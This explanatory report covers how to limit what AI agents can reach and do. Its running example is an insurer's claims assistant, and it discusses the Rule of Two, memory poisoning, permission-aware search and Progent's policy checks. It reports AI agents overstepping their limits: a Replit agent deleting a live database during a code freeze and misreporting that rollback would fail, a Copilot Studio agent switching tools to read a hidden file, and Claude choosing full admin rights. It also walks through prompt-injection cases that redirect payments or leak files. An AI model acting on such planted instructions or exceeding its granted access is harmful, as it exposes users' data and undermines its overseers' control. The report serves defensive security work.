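The trifecta covers only the theft of data, and an injection can also lead an agent to alter or destroy it. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October, extends the idea to such actions. It takes its name from a rule for programmers working on Chromium, the project behind Google's browser. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta wants an agent to have at most two of these properties in one session:

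- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something, such as a record or a setting. A new session begins with a fresh context window. Meta says an agent that needs all three properties in one session should not run autonomously and needs at least supervision by a person or some other reliable check.

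Meta's main example is Email-Bot, an imaginary assistant that summarises new mail, searches the user's inbox and sends replies. An attacker sends a spam email with instructions for the bot to collect the inbox's private contents and forward them to the attacker. Meta gives three ways to prevent this, and the insurer has the same three choices.

| Configuration | Email-Bot | The insurer's assistant |
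|---|---|---|
| [BC], without untrusted input | Processes mail only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends | Could work on the insurer's own records, but not on claimants' emails |
| [AC], without sensitive access | Has no sensitive data or systems, for instance in a test environment | Could explain how to make a claim, but not open a file |
| [AB], without free communication | Sends new mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | Could read files and email, but reply only to approved addresses or after a handler's check |

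[AB] suits the insurer best, but having a registered address isn't enough to make someone a "trusted recipient". A fraudster with a genuine policy has one too. If the assistant can open every file and write to every registered address, the fraudster can ask for a neighbour's medical report and have it delivered. The mail server has to check that the reply concerns the recipient's own claim, which is hard to do by reading the text.

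Meta applies the rule to three more hypothetical agents. A travel assistant searches the web and knows the user's private details, so it is [AB]. It has to ask before booking anything, and it can't visit web addresses it composed itself. A research assistant that browses the web freely is [AC] and runs in a sandbox without the user's logged-in accounts. A programming agent with access to live internal systems is [BC], and Meta filters its sources by author to keep out untrusted text.

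An agent can also change configuration within a session, if it does so in a safe order. Meta's example starts as [AC], with access to the internet, and makes a one-way switch to [B] by disabling communication before it opens internal systems. Suppose the insurer's assistant looks up repair prices on the web and then opens a claim file to compare them. An instruction planted in a web page may still be in the context window when the file is opened, but with communication off, the assistant has no way to send the file anywhere. The switch has to be one-way because the planted instruction and the private file are now in the same window. If the assistant could turn communication back on, the instruction could still cause it to send the file out.

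### Objections to the rule

An agent with only two of the properties can still do harm. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, liked the rule and thought that adding state changes solved the trifecta's main weakness. He then noticed that Meta's diagram labelled the overlap of [A] and [C] as "safe", although an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do damage without seeing any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that [B] covers any sensitive system, so an agent without [B] can change only things that don't matter, for example in a tight sandbox. Meta changed the label to "lower risk".

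The rule still holds under Ayzenberg's reply, but applying it depends on judging which systems are sensitive. The support chatbot that emailed a phishing message on request did not need any private records, so its engineers might well have classed it as [AC]. Under Ayzenberg's reading, a mail server that sends from the company's own address is probably a sensitive system, which would give the chatbot all three properties. An organisation therefore has to list what each action could do before it can apply the rule properly.

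Meta counts properties within a session, so an agent may read strangers' mail in one session and make payments in the next. But an instruction saved in the agent's memory during the first session can affect what it does in the second. *MemHarmBench* (2026) gives the example of an imported note containing an instruction to use a company called Harbor Clearing in future expense summaries. The agent stores this as a default rule. When the user asks for a routine summary in a later session, the agent names Harbor Clearing as the recipient instead of Northstar Travel. The rest of the summary is what the user wanted, so the user has little reason to be suspicious.

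*Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that outside content caused assistants including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to store false memories about their users. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), instructions that researchers had planted in the memories of two agents, Hermes and OpenClaw, influenced later sessions in every class of attack, with no further action by the attacker. This happened less often with OpenClaw, which searches its memory only when the model calls a tool to do so, than with Hermes, which loads its memory at the start of each session. *Zombie Agents* (2026) found that malicious instructions could survive even when an agent shortened or summarised its notes.

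To apply the Rule of Two to an agent with memory, the insurer would have to treat any note as untrusted input if the agent wrote it after reading untrusted content. An agent that loads such notes has property [A] in every session, whatever else it reads. McKerchar adds that an injection can spread further when agents share a store of information.

Human approval is the weakest way to satisfy the rule. Meta says that following the rule reduces the severity of the risks "deterministically", which is true when a mail server refuses to send to an unknown address, but not when the only barrier is a handler with 60 drafts to check before lunch. Anthropic found that people approved 93% of requests, but most of those were probably harmless, so the rate doesn't show how many bad requests people let through. Even a careful approver only makes a loss less likely, not smaller. If the insurer's handlers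 caught nine in ten malicious drafts, the shared account's expected exposure would fall from 200,000 to 20,000 files a year, as it would with a model ten times as resistant. A single missed draft could still expose every file the account can reach.

Meta acknowledges this weakness, giving the example of a user who blindly confirms a warning. It also says the rule is not enough to protect against agent mistakes, hallucinations, excessive privileges, spam or help given to attackers, or against less serious results of injection, such as misinformation in an answer. The rule is a poor fit for some useful agents, including background processes that nobody is available to supervise. Meta says the rule supplements least privilege and does not replace it.

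These limits matter because an agent can satisfy the rule and still have a huge blast radius. Meta's programming agent is [BC] and could wreck a live system by mistake. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, the malicious prompt came from an employee. Most organisations would count an employee as a trustworthy source, which would make Claude Code [BC] too, yet it sent out the employee's cloud credentials.

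### Dropping to the author's privileges

Meta's rule divides text into trustworthy and untrustworthy, but an insurer deals with handlers, managers, claimants, garages and strangers, who all have different rights. David C recommends a simple approach from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista on X. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. A model reading a stranger's email should therefore have no tools that the insurer wouldn't give the stranger.

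If the insurer did this, an assistant reading a claimant's email could open only that claimant's file, and it could open no files if the sender had no policy. This setup is the last row of the exposure table, with one expected exposure a year. In most cases, the attacker would be exposing their own claim.

Most tasks involve text from several people. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, give a formal version of the rule that covers this. Let DC be the set of people whose information influenced an action a. The system permits a only if

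P(u, a) holds for every u in DC,

where P(u, a) means that the organisation's existing access rules allow person u to do a. In their example, Ava asks an agent to update a customer record with the status given in a report by Ben. Both have now influenced the update, so both must have permission to make it. The system doesn't need to detect an injection. If Ben's report contains a hidden instruction to delete the record, the deletion goes ahead only if Ben and Ava could each have deleted it themselves.

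Buckley and Schroeder de Witt trace this to K. J. Biba's low-water-mark rule of 1977, under which a program that reads less trustworthy data becomes less trusted. Their version tracks individual authors instead of a single level of trust. In both, reading more can only reduce what a program may do, so the order of work matters. Suppose one task relies on Ava's document and needs her permission, and a second relies on Ben's document and needs his. An agent that reads both documents first can do neither task. If it reads Ava's, finishes her task and then opens Ben's, it can do both, provided Ben has permission for his. Reordering doesn't help if a single action needs both documents and one of the authors lacks permission.

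The insurer would have this problem every day. A claimant emails a repair invoice, and the handler asks the assistant to enter the amount in the claims ledger. The claimant has influenced the entry but has no right to edit the ledger, so the system blocks it. The handler would then have to enter the amount by hand, or the insurer would have to give claimants a narrow right to propose an amount for approval.

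The rule also depends on accurate records of authorship. If Ava copies an attacker's text into a new document and the system lists only Ava as the author, the attacker's influence disappears from the record and the agent regains Ava's full privileges. The system must therefore list everyone who wrote text that went into the new document. This would also deal with poisoned memories, since a note based on an email would still list the email's author. Authorship records can also miss an attacker who writes nothing. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt describe an attacker who controls a mail gateway and influences the agent by passing on one genuine message while holding back another that contradicts it.

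Their proof that the rule prevents an agent from exceeding anyone's authority depends on such records being complete, and it does not cover messages. Permission for an action also does not imply that its recipient or amount is safe, so the insurer would still need a separate check on where each reply goes. In tests with language models, Buckley and Schroeder de Witt have so far used only tasks that read data, so nobody yet knows how much useful work the system would block.

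## How can a model be limited to the data its user may see?

To limit the assistant to one handler's cases, the insurer has to replace the shared account and use software other than the model to control which files each request can reach.

### Why a prompt is not access control

The assistant already has instructions to discuss a claim only with the claimant and the handler in charge. But by the time it applies them, the search program has copied the claim into the model's context window, where only the model's tendency to obey protects it. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, part of a widely used list of security risks, advises that permission checks "must not be delegated to the LLM" because they have to be deterministic and auditable. An auditor can look up in a permission table who was able to open a file last March, but can't find that out from a paragraph of instructions.

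Tests support this advice. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) reports extracting a protected secret from the instructions of 296 of 363 models, although the secret was only a code in a game and the list included older and niche models. Using a second model to control access doesn't solve the problem either. *ARBITER* (2025) describes a filter in which language models judge whether a person's role allows them to see a document. The filter was right 85% of the time, which the paper describes as not good enough to deploy.

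A model can also leak a secret that it refuses to reveal. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) put secret numbers into the context windows of eight commercial models with instructions to protect them. The models refused all 160 direct requests, but the researchers could still infer secrets from replies to harmless, unrelated requests. They recovered a four-digit secret in full 82% of the time from the most affected model, Claude Opus 4.6, while two of the eight models leaked nothing useful about secrets of that length. More detailed confidentiality instructions made the leak worse. The researchers did no better than chance at guessing each digit of Opus 4.6's secret when the model had a one-line instruction, but got 64% of the digits right when it had a long policy.

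The reliable time to check whether a user may see a file is before its text enters the model's context window. A file that the search program never retrieves can't appear in the reply, whatever the model does.

### Searching with the user's permissions

With a shared account, the file store can't identify which handler made a request. Engineers often build systems this way. *AI agents are exposing a security gap* (RK, 2026) explains that giving service accounts far more access than a task needs is the fastest way to get a demo working, and that the same permissions then go into production.

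The alternative is to run each search as the handler. The handler logs in, and the login system issues a signed token that identifies them and their groups. The assistant's software attaches the token to the search request. Microsoft's Azure AI Search, for example, checks the token, compares the user and groups with the permissions stored beside each document, and returns only the documents that match. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes a similar policy for ChatGPT, in which the apps that users connect do not override permissions in the source system.

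Azure also offers a simpler method, in which the application passes the user's name or group to the search engine as plain text and the engine looks for matching documents. This works only if the name comes from the login session. If the model fills in the name in a tool call, a prompt injection can replace it with a manager's name.

The program that builds the index, the searchable copy of the documents, still needs broad access. Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes a project for a customer with highly sensitive files in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for storing shared documents. The engineers advise against the common choice of letting the indexing program read every site in the company. They used a permission that covers only the sites an administrator grants by name. Azure's own SharePoint indexer, by contrast, needs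 full control of the sites to copy their permissions. But it can run on a schedule with no language model involved, so an attacker who bypasses a model's safety policies doesn't gain the indexer's credential.

### Filtering before ranking

Let D be the set of all documents, u the user and q the question. A search program gives each document a score for how well it matches q and returns the best k. The permission-aware version is:

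results(u, q) = the k highest-scoring documents among those d in D for which permitted(u, d) is true.

The order matters. Suppose a handler called Priya asks about back injuries at the Northgate warehouse, and the program returns the two best documents.

| Rank | Document | Score | Can Priya open it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harris claim | 0.93 | No |
| 2 | Fraud team's note on Northgate | 0.90 | No |
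| 3 | Okafor claim | 0.86 | Yes |
| 4 | Lindqvist claim | 0.79 | Yes |

If the program filters first, Priya gets the Okafor and Lindqvist claims. If it ranks first, it fetches the Harris claim and the fraud note, removes both and returns nothing. The assistant then wrongly tells Priya that there are no such claims.

The empty result also suggests to Priya that files she can't open match her question better than her own do. By trying "Northgate fraud investigation" and similar phrases, she could find out what the fraud team is working on. The forbidden text has also already left the file store. It may remain in a log, and one programming error in the filter would put it in the context window. Microsoft's engineers list filtering after retrieval as a pitfall for this reason.

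Fetching more documents before filtering may still leave too few that the user is allowed to see. A handler can open 500 of the insurer's 200,000 files, or 0.25%. If the ranking were unrelated to which handler each file belonged to, a list of ten would contain none of the handler's own files about 97.5% of the time, and the program would have to fetch an average of 4,000 files to find ten the handler could open. Real searches do better because handlers mostly ask about their own claimants by name.

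The permission filter does not change what the permitted documents contain. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that a low-security document with a planted instruction can pass every permission check and steer the model. The filter still limits the damage to documents the user could open.

### Permissions that have changed

Most search indexes keep their own copy of the permissions, because checking each document's permissions in the file store for every search would be slow. The copy goes out of date. Suppose the insurer moves a handler called Tom to marketing at 10:00 on Monday and removes his access to the injury claims folder. If the index copies permissions at 2:00 every night, Tom can still search the injury claims for another 16 hours. If it copies permissions only on Sundays, he keeps that access for almost six days.

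Tom may keep his access even longer than that. In the preview version of Azure's SharePoint indexer, each run picks up permission changes for files that have their own permissions. If a file inherits its permissions from a folder or site, as Tom's files do, an engineer has to request a refresh. Amazon's equivalent can also lag after a user changes groups, because it determines group membership from data it collected earlier, according to AWS's *Document-level access controls*. Azure also supports no more than 1,000 permission entries per SharePoint file, and Microsoft warns that it may not enforce any beyond that limit.

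Microsoft's engineers recommend refreshing the index more often for more sensitive content and having SharePoint trigger an update when permissions change, though their own customer accepted a delay. The insurer could also check permissions in the live file store for the few documents that pass the filter, just before they enter the context window. A list of ten would need ten quick lookups. If a document fails the check, the program discards it and takes the next permitted one.

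### Files shared too widely

A permission filter enforces existing permissions, which may be much broader than anyone intended. Suppose somebody in the insurer's personnel department saved a list of planned redundancies, d, in a folder open to the whole company. Then permitted(u, d) is true for every employee u. Security engineers call this oversharing.

In a sketch posted on TikTok on 1 December 2026, an employee called Brenda asks Microsoft 365 Copilot to help with her goals and learns from a restructuring file that her job ends in February. John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, explains that Copilot shows users only what they already have permission to view. But those permissions can cover too much, through public links, sites shared with everyone and group memberships that nobody has reviewed in years. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the agent security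 company Zenity, told John of many cases in which agents had revealed important information to employees who should not have had access. Zenity sells protection against this problem, and the article does not say how many cases there were.

Such files used to be partly protected because they were hard to find. Microsoft's *It’s not a security vulnerability that users can access files* (2020) had already pointed out that a hard-to-find file is still accessible, but people might have needed hours to find one and usually gave up. An assistant searches everything in seconds, and its user may come across the file without looking for it.

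Oversharing has slowed adoption of these products. *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026) reports a survey by the software company CoreView in which two-thirds of organisations had delayed or cancelled Copilot deployments because the tool might expose confidential data.

The solution is to correct the permissions, starting with folders open to everyone. That takes time, so Microsoft offers a temporary measure called Restricted Content Discovery, which hides a chosen SharePoint site from company-wide search and from Copilot. The files stay in the index, but Office365ITPros' *How SharePoint Online Restricted Content Discovery Works* (2025) explains that each has a flag that makes Copilot ignore it. For sites with more than 500,000 items, the change can take over a week to have full effect, according to Collab365's *Microsoft adds setting to hide SharePoint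 sites from Copilot and search*.

In November 2026 an agent got around this measure without being asked to. *Restricted Content Discovery Hides Files. It Doesn't Stop Your Agents* (Heil, 2026) describes a test in which Julian Kusenberg and Tomislav Karafilov hid a site containing two Word documents. Copilot's chat and search found nothing. They then asked an agent built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making custom agents, about a distinctive word in one of the documents. The agent searched by keyword, then by meaning, then with variations, and found nothing. It then switched to a tool that lists a site's files by date, saw the hidden document, read it and summarised it.

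This was one small test, and no access control failed, because the user had permission to open the document. But it shows the risk of relying on a file staying hidden, since the flag affected the searches but not the agent's other tool. Microsoft's separate Restricted Access Control setting limits who can open a site. With it in place, the agent's choice of tool should make no difference for users outside the permitted group.

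### When Copilot ignored confidentiality labels

Organisations can also label individual documents and emails as confidential and set a data loss prevention policy that keeps Copilot from processing them. This protection failed early in 2026. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) reports that customers first noticed on 21 January that Copilot Chat was using emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their confidential labels. Microsoft attributed the failure to a "code issue" in a notice published on 3 February, and was distributing a fix by 10 February. TahawulTech reports that the notice also appeared on a support site for England's National Health Service, which said that no patient information had been exposed.

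According to CPO Magazine, Microsoft's defence was that nobody saw a summary of a message they couldn't already access. If so, the ordinary permissions worked and limited the damage. But customers had decided that these emails should not reach a language model, and for some weeks Copilot processed them anyway. When Copilot reads an email, a prompt injection in any other message it reads at the same time could expose that email's contents.

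The two layers behaved differently because they have opposite defaults. The label policy, like Restricted Content Discovery, leaves the material in the index and relies on Copilot to skip it, so a bug in the code that skips it lets the material through. Permissions deny access unless it has been granted, as Saltzer and Schroeder recommended, so a bug is more likely to lock somebody out.

Labels have other gaps even when the software works. Office365ITPros tested the repaired policy with a confidential email about an invented Project Bunny. Copilot did not reveal the contents, but its reply confirmed that it had found an internal reference to the project. Bertram (2026) warns in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP* that titles and citations can still leak, as can files that users upload into the chat.

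Controls based on labels also require files to be labeled. Microsoft plans a control for January 2027 that would exclude unlabeled sensitive files and emails from the answers of its Cowork assistant, according to Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026). Since July 2026, files that Copilot creates have inherited the highest label among their sources. Kusenberg (2026) confirmed this in *Copilot Created the Document* with a report on a fictional acquisition. Without this inheritance, a summary of a confidential document could lack the original's protection.

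### Customers of one service

Suppose the insurer rents its assistant from a software company that serves 40 insurers. A mistake could show one insurer's claims to a competitor. The software company can give each insurer a separate database and index, which costs more but prevents a badly written query from returning another insurer's data. Or it can keep everything in one database and mark each row with its owner. But if programmers have to limit every query to one insurer's rows themselves, one of them will eventually forget.

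Row-level security moves that condition into the database, which adds it to every query. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting retrieval systems, cites an experiment in which this cut leakage between customers from 0.2% to zero in 1,000 queries. If both figures come from 1,000 queries, the difference is two leaks against none, which is weak evidence by itself. A better reason to use row-level security is that queries stay restricted even if a developer forgets the condition, provided that the application's own account can't switch the rule off.

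Copies of the data need the same separation. Many services save money by caching answers and reusing them when a question is repeated. If the cache matches questions by wording alone, a claims handler at one insurer who asks for "the settlement offer on the Harris claim" may receive an answer about another insurer's Mr Harris. Filtering the search doesn't prevent this, because a cached answer is returned without a new search. The cache has to store each answer under the user and their current permissions as well as the question.

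Conversation memory causes the same problem more slowly. If the assistant saves a note about a claim while Tom is handling it, the note remains available to him after he moves to marketing. The insurer can prevent this by recording which files each note came from and checking Tom's permission for those files whenever the assistant loads the note. If a team shares a note, the insurer needs to check each member's permission.

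Search by meaning adds one more copy of the text. The program turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. *SoK* found that embeddings can leak the text, although they look like gibberish and people often assume they hide it. It also found that few researchers have proposed ways to prevent this. The insurer should therefore protect an embedding as carefully as the medical report it came from, and delete both together.

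### Secrets in the model's weights

Everything so far assumes that the data is stored outside the model. An organisation can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on the organisation's own documents. This changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. A medical report that the model has memorised is spread across many weights, so there is no row or file to label with its owner's name. The rule permitted(u, d) can't be applied, because there is no document d to check. Every handler uses the same weights, so any handler could potentially get anything the model learned. The insurer also can't revoke access or delete a report by changing a record.

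Developers can train a separate model for each group of users with different access, but training an adapter for each group takes less compute. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that works with a shared base model. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) describes an approach called Permissioned LLMs, which fine-tunes on data divided by domain, such as finance. If ordinary code selects the adapter based on the user's login, no prompt can extract information that only another group's adapter contains.

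Separate adapters suit a few large, stable groups. If the insurer had ten departments and employees could belong to any combination of them, there would be 1,023 possible combinations. Researchers have experimented with merging adapters to avoid training one for each combination. If each of the 100 handlers had an adapter, passing a case from one handler to another would mean retraining two adapters.

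Another option is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect a result. Let M be a training procedure that includes some randomness, and let D and D′ be two sets of training data that differ only in one person's records. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Here ε sets how much the probabilities may differ, and δ is a small allowance for cases that break that limit. With ε = 0.1 and δ close to zero, including a claimant's file makes any outcome at most about 10.5% more likely. With ε = 5, it can make an outcome up to about 148 times as likely. Engineers usually enforce these limits by capping how much each example can change the weights and adding random noise.

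Differential privacy reduces memorisation, but it can't give different users access to different data. It hides the claimant's bank details from everyone, including the handler who needs them. It also protects one person's details better than it protects a secret that appears in many people's files. If the same confidential fraud rule appears in ten people's files, the limit on how much those files can change the probability of any output rises from a factor of e^ε to e^(10ε), which is about 22,000 when ε = 1. Researchers have also applied differential privacy to retrieval. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) finds that such protections commonly reduce usefulness, speed or the quality of the search results.

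Most organisations will find it simpler to keep secrets out of training. The insurer can fine-tune a model on letters written in its style about invented claimants, and retrieve the real files when a handler needs them. *SerenAI* (2026), a design for an AI system that handles confidential documents, excludes customers' documents from general training. If a customer's contract allows training on its data, the design calls for an adapter used only by that customer, a list of what went into it, and tests of whether anyone can extract the training data.

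### Documents that mix sensitive and ordinary information

A single claim file can contain a repair estimate that a garage is allowed to see and a psychiatric report that it isn't. Srivastav, Pape and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Candour*, argue that permissions on whole documents can't handle this well, and that dividing millions of documents into finer pieces is impractical. They trained models to read everything and adjust the detail of each answer to the user's role, so that an analyst might learn about revenue trends and an executive might also learn about planned acquisitions. On business and medical tests, the trained models disclosed the appropriate amount 53–90% of the time, compared with 7–51% for other methods.

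This is a large improvement, but the model still has the secret in its context window, and even in the best result one answer in ten has too much or too little detail. Srivastav and colleagues rely on other defences to stop prompt injection that changes the user's role. Their method would be most useful for adjusting answers for different people who are all allowed to see the file. To keep the psychiatric report from the garage, the insurer should store it separately, which is feasible when it arrives as its own attachment. A claimant's long email about the car, the accident and their depression is harder to divide.

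### Redaction and placeholders

When the model needs only part of a document, software can remove the rest before the text enters the context window. Redaction deletes the sensitive words, while tokenisation replaces each identifier with a placeholder, or token, and keeps the real value in a separate store. (These tokens are unrelated to the pieces of words that a model processes.) The assistant might read that PERSON_1 wants a payment to ACCOUNT_1 and draft a letter beginning "Dear PERSON_1". Another program then puts the real name back. Because the model never had the account number, no injection can make the model reveal it.

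The program that restores the values needs its own permission check. Otherwise an attacker could have the assistant write "The account is ACCOUNT_1" in an email to a stranger, and the program would fill in the real account number.

Placeholders should be random. Some systems compute them from the identifier with a hash function, which turns any input into a fixed-length code that is hard to reverse directly. But an eight-digit account number has only 100 million possible values, so an attacker who knows the function can compute the code for each one and look for a match. Including a secret key in the computation prevents this as long as the attacker doesn't obtain the key.

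Software also misses identifiers, especially nicknames and misspellings. If it catches 99% of identifiers and a long claim file contains 200, it will miss two on average. If misses are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 - 0.99^200, or about 87%.

Removing every name can still leave a person recognisable. Suppose a file describes a 61-year-old lifeboat volunteer who lost two fingers in a named harbour on 3 March. Anyone in the village would know who it was, and a model with web search could probably find the local newspaper's report. The insurer could replace the harbour with a region and the date with a year, but a handler may need the exact place and date to assess the claim. Using the same placeholder for a person in every file adds to the risk, because someone could combine details from several files that look harmless separately. New placeholders for each task prevent that,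 but the assistant then can't tell that two claims came from the same person.

Information left in the context window can also subtly affect the model's output. Fairoze and colleagues trained a classifier to infer facts about users, such as health conditions, from an assistant's routine replies. At a false alarm rate of 2.4%, it detected 14% of the true facts, while a general-purpose model looking for the same facts in the text detected 8.2%. This leak is modest, but replacing names and account numbers would not remove it, because the health condition would still be in the context window.

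## How narrow can an agent's credentials and permissions be made?

Running each search with the handler's permissions cuts the number of files the assistant can reach from 200,000 to 500. But suppose Priya's login also lets her approve repair payments, change a claimant's bank details and delete documents from her cases. If the assistant works under her login, a prompt injection in a garage's invoice could lead it to do any of these things, even though Priya only asked for a summary of the invoice.

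### Inherited rights and separate identities

An agent that inherits its user's full rights is easy to install, and it can't show users anything they couldn't open themselves. But it has more rights than it needs, and the insurer's logs record its actions under Priya's name, so an investigator can't tell which payments she approved and which the assistant did. The insurer also can't lock the assistant out without locking Priya out too.

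Giving the agent its own identity solves both problems. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with security agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, advises developers to make each agent a "distinct principal" with its own cryptographic keys or certificates. A principal is any person or program that a system can grant rights to.

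An agent with its own identity can still have far too many permissions. The guidance describes a hypothetical purchasing agent with broad access to email, contracts and financial systems. An attacker who takes over a minor tool used by the agent can turn the agent into a "confused deputy", using its permissions to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because they show the actions of a trusted agent.

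Anthropic considers it an open question whether agents should have their own identity or inherit their user's permissions, and suspects that the answer is a blend. One way to blend them is to allow only what every limit permits. Let R_agent be the actions that the assistant's own account may take, R_user those that the handler may take, and R_task those that the current task needs. The assistant may then take only the actions in

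R_agent ∩ R_user ∩ R_task.

If the insurer never gives the assistant's account the right to approve payments, the assistant can't approve one on Priya's behalf, even though she could do it herself. It can't open other handlers' files because Priya can't, and it can't open her other 499 cases because its access is limited to the task. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's rule would also require the permission of everyone whose text influenced the action.

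### Tokens for a single task

The login system can put these limits and an expiry time into the signed token it issues. For Priya's request, the token might let the assistant read the Okafor claim and add a note to it until 10:15. The file store checks the signature and the limits on every request.

An agent's permissions have to be checked every time it uses them. In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate, a customer-support agent keeps relying on permission decisions made when it started up. An attacker who has taken over a scheduling component can then use the agent to reach sensitive account functions, because no program checks the permission again.

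A short expiry time limits how long a stolen token works, but not what a thief can do with it before then. A program could copy all 500 of Priya's files well within 15 minutes, while a token limited to one claim exposes only that claim, even if it lasts all day. Expiry helps most when somebody finds a token months later in a log or a forgotten file.

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the user's own. Anthropic keeps the user's credentials in the real computer's keychain and gives the virtual machine a token with reduced rights that belongs to one session. Revoking that token leaves the user's own login working. An attacker who controls the code in the virtual machine can still do whatever the token permits, but can't take the user's main credentials from there.

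OpenAI's Codex cloud, which runs a programming agent on the company's servers, deletes secrets before the agent starts. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a setup phase that can use the network and any configured secrets to install the software the project needs, followed by an agent phase that has no secrets and, by default, no internet access. This works well for a password needed only to download a private software package, provided that the setup script doesn't leave a copy in a project file. The insurer's assistant needs the file store all day, so its engineers can't delete the file store's password before work begins.

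### Brokers

They can instead put the password in a broker, an ordinary program that holds a secret and uses it on the agent's behalf. When the assistant asks for the repair estimate in the Okafor claim, the broker adds the password and sends the request to the file store, and the assistant receives only the document. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, Claude could send out an employee's cloud credentials because they were in a file it could read.

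A broker stops an attacker from stealing the password, but if it forwards every request, the attacker can still use the assistant to retrieve the Harris claim. The broker therefore has to check what each request is for. Engineers also have to make sure the broker never returns the password by accident, for instance in an error message that repeats the full request.

### Read-only access and the Replit deletion

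The easiest way to narrow an agent's rights is often to remove its ability to change anything. Anthropic says that a company can deploy an agent with read-only database access far more broadly than one that writes to live systems. Read-only access prevents the agent from altering or destroying records, but not from disclosing them. Some useful permissions fall between read-only access and full control. Cowork, for example, can let Claude read and write files in a folder but not delete them. The insurer could let its assistant propose entries in the claims ledger but not edit existing ones.

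In July 2025, an agent with too much write access deleted a live database of business executives' contact details. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was using the agent to build an app on Replit, a platform for writing and running software. The deletion happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, which quotes an article in Fast Company, explains that Lemkin built the app entirely on Replit and used Replit's own database.

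Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion on 20 July in a statement reproduced by NDTV. He wrote that the agent "in development deleted data from the production database", which was "unacceptable and should never be possible". Development is where programmers experiment, and production is the live system that customers use.

The agent's connection to the live database let it delete the data without defeating any access control, and the freeze was an instruction that it could ignore. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent also told Lemkin a rollback would not work, but Lemkin recovered the data himself.

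Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from production ones and by developing a mode in which the agent can only plan. Tom's Hardware reports that the company also promised to enforce the freeze command. Separating the databases is the most dependable of these changes, because an agent without permission to delete production data can't delete it, however it interprets its instructions.

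Agents outside Replit have made this kind of mistake too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists incidents from the company's log in which Claude deleted shared branches of a code project after misreading an instruction, and tried to restructure a production database.

Agents can also choose overly broad permissions when asked to set up access. In a case from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an employee asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, but an automatic check stopped it. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to prohibit agents from changing their own privileges.

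### Checking each tool call

A token works well for limits such as access to only one claim until 10:15. Other limits depend on the details of an action, such as which document goes to which address. A policy check, which can run inside the broker, enforces these limits by comparing every tool call with a list of rules before the call runs.

Suppose Priya asks the assistant to send Mrs Okafor her repair estimate, and the garage's covering email contains a hidden instruction to send a stranger the medical report from the Harris claim. The policy for this task lets the assistant read the Okafor claim and email the estimate to Mrs Okafor's registered address. A company-wide rule forbids emailing medical reports. The check blocks any call that no rule allows.

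| Proposed call | Arguments | Rule | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read file | Okafor claim, repair estimate | Reading the Okafor claim is allowed | Allow |
| Read file | Harris claim, medical report | No rule allows it | Block |
| Send email | Stranger's address, repair estimate | The address is not the registered one | Block |
| Send email | Mrs Okafor's address, her medical report | Emailing medical reports is forbidden | Block |
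| Send email | Mrs Okafor's address, repair estimate | Emailing the estimate to this address is allowed | Allow |

The check gives the same result whether or not the assistant has been fooled, so it doesn't need to detect the deception. It also can't assess the wording of the email.

### Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks calls in this way. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments. Rules that forbid a call take priority over rules that allow it, and the system blocks any call that matches no rule. It then returns the reason to the agent so the agent can continue with the rest of the task.

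Progent can also use a language model to draft a policy for each task from the user's request, before the agent opens any untrusted content. Some tasks need more permissions than this first policy grants. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice, and the first policy lets the agent only search for that email. The list includes sharing a summary of recent emails on Slack, so the agent then needs permission to read those emails and post a message.

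An attacker can ask for more permissions in the same way. One of the recent emails tells the agent to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Progent therefore treats changes that add permissions differently from changes that remove them. Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that P′ allows nothing that P did not. To check this, Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. If the solver finds a call that P′ allows and P blocks, the change needs approval. Even if the email fools the model that drafts the policy, the model can't add the right to send email without that approval.

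Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with planted injections.

| Protection on AgentDojo | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 39.9% |
| Policy written from the user's request and never changed | 2.5% |
| Policy updated during the task, with every added permission approved automatically | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the policy and every added permission | 0% |

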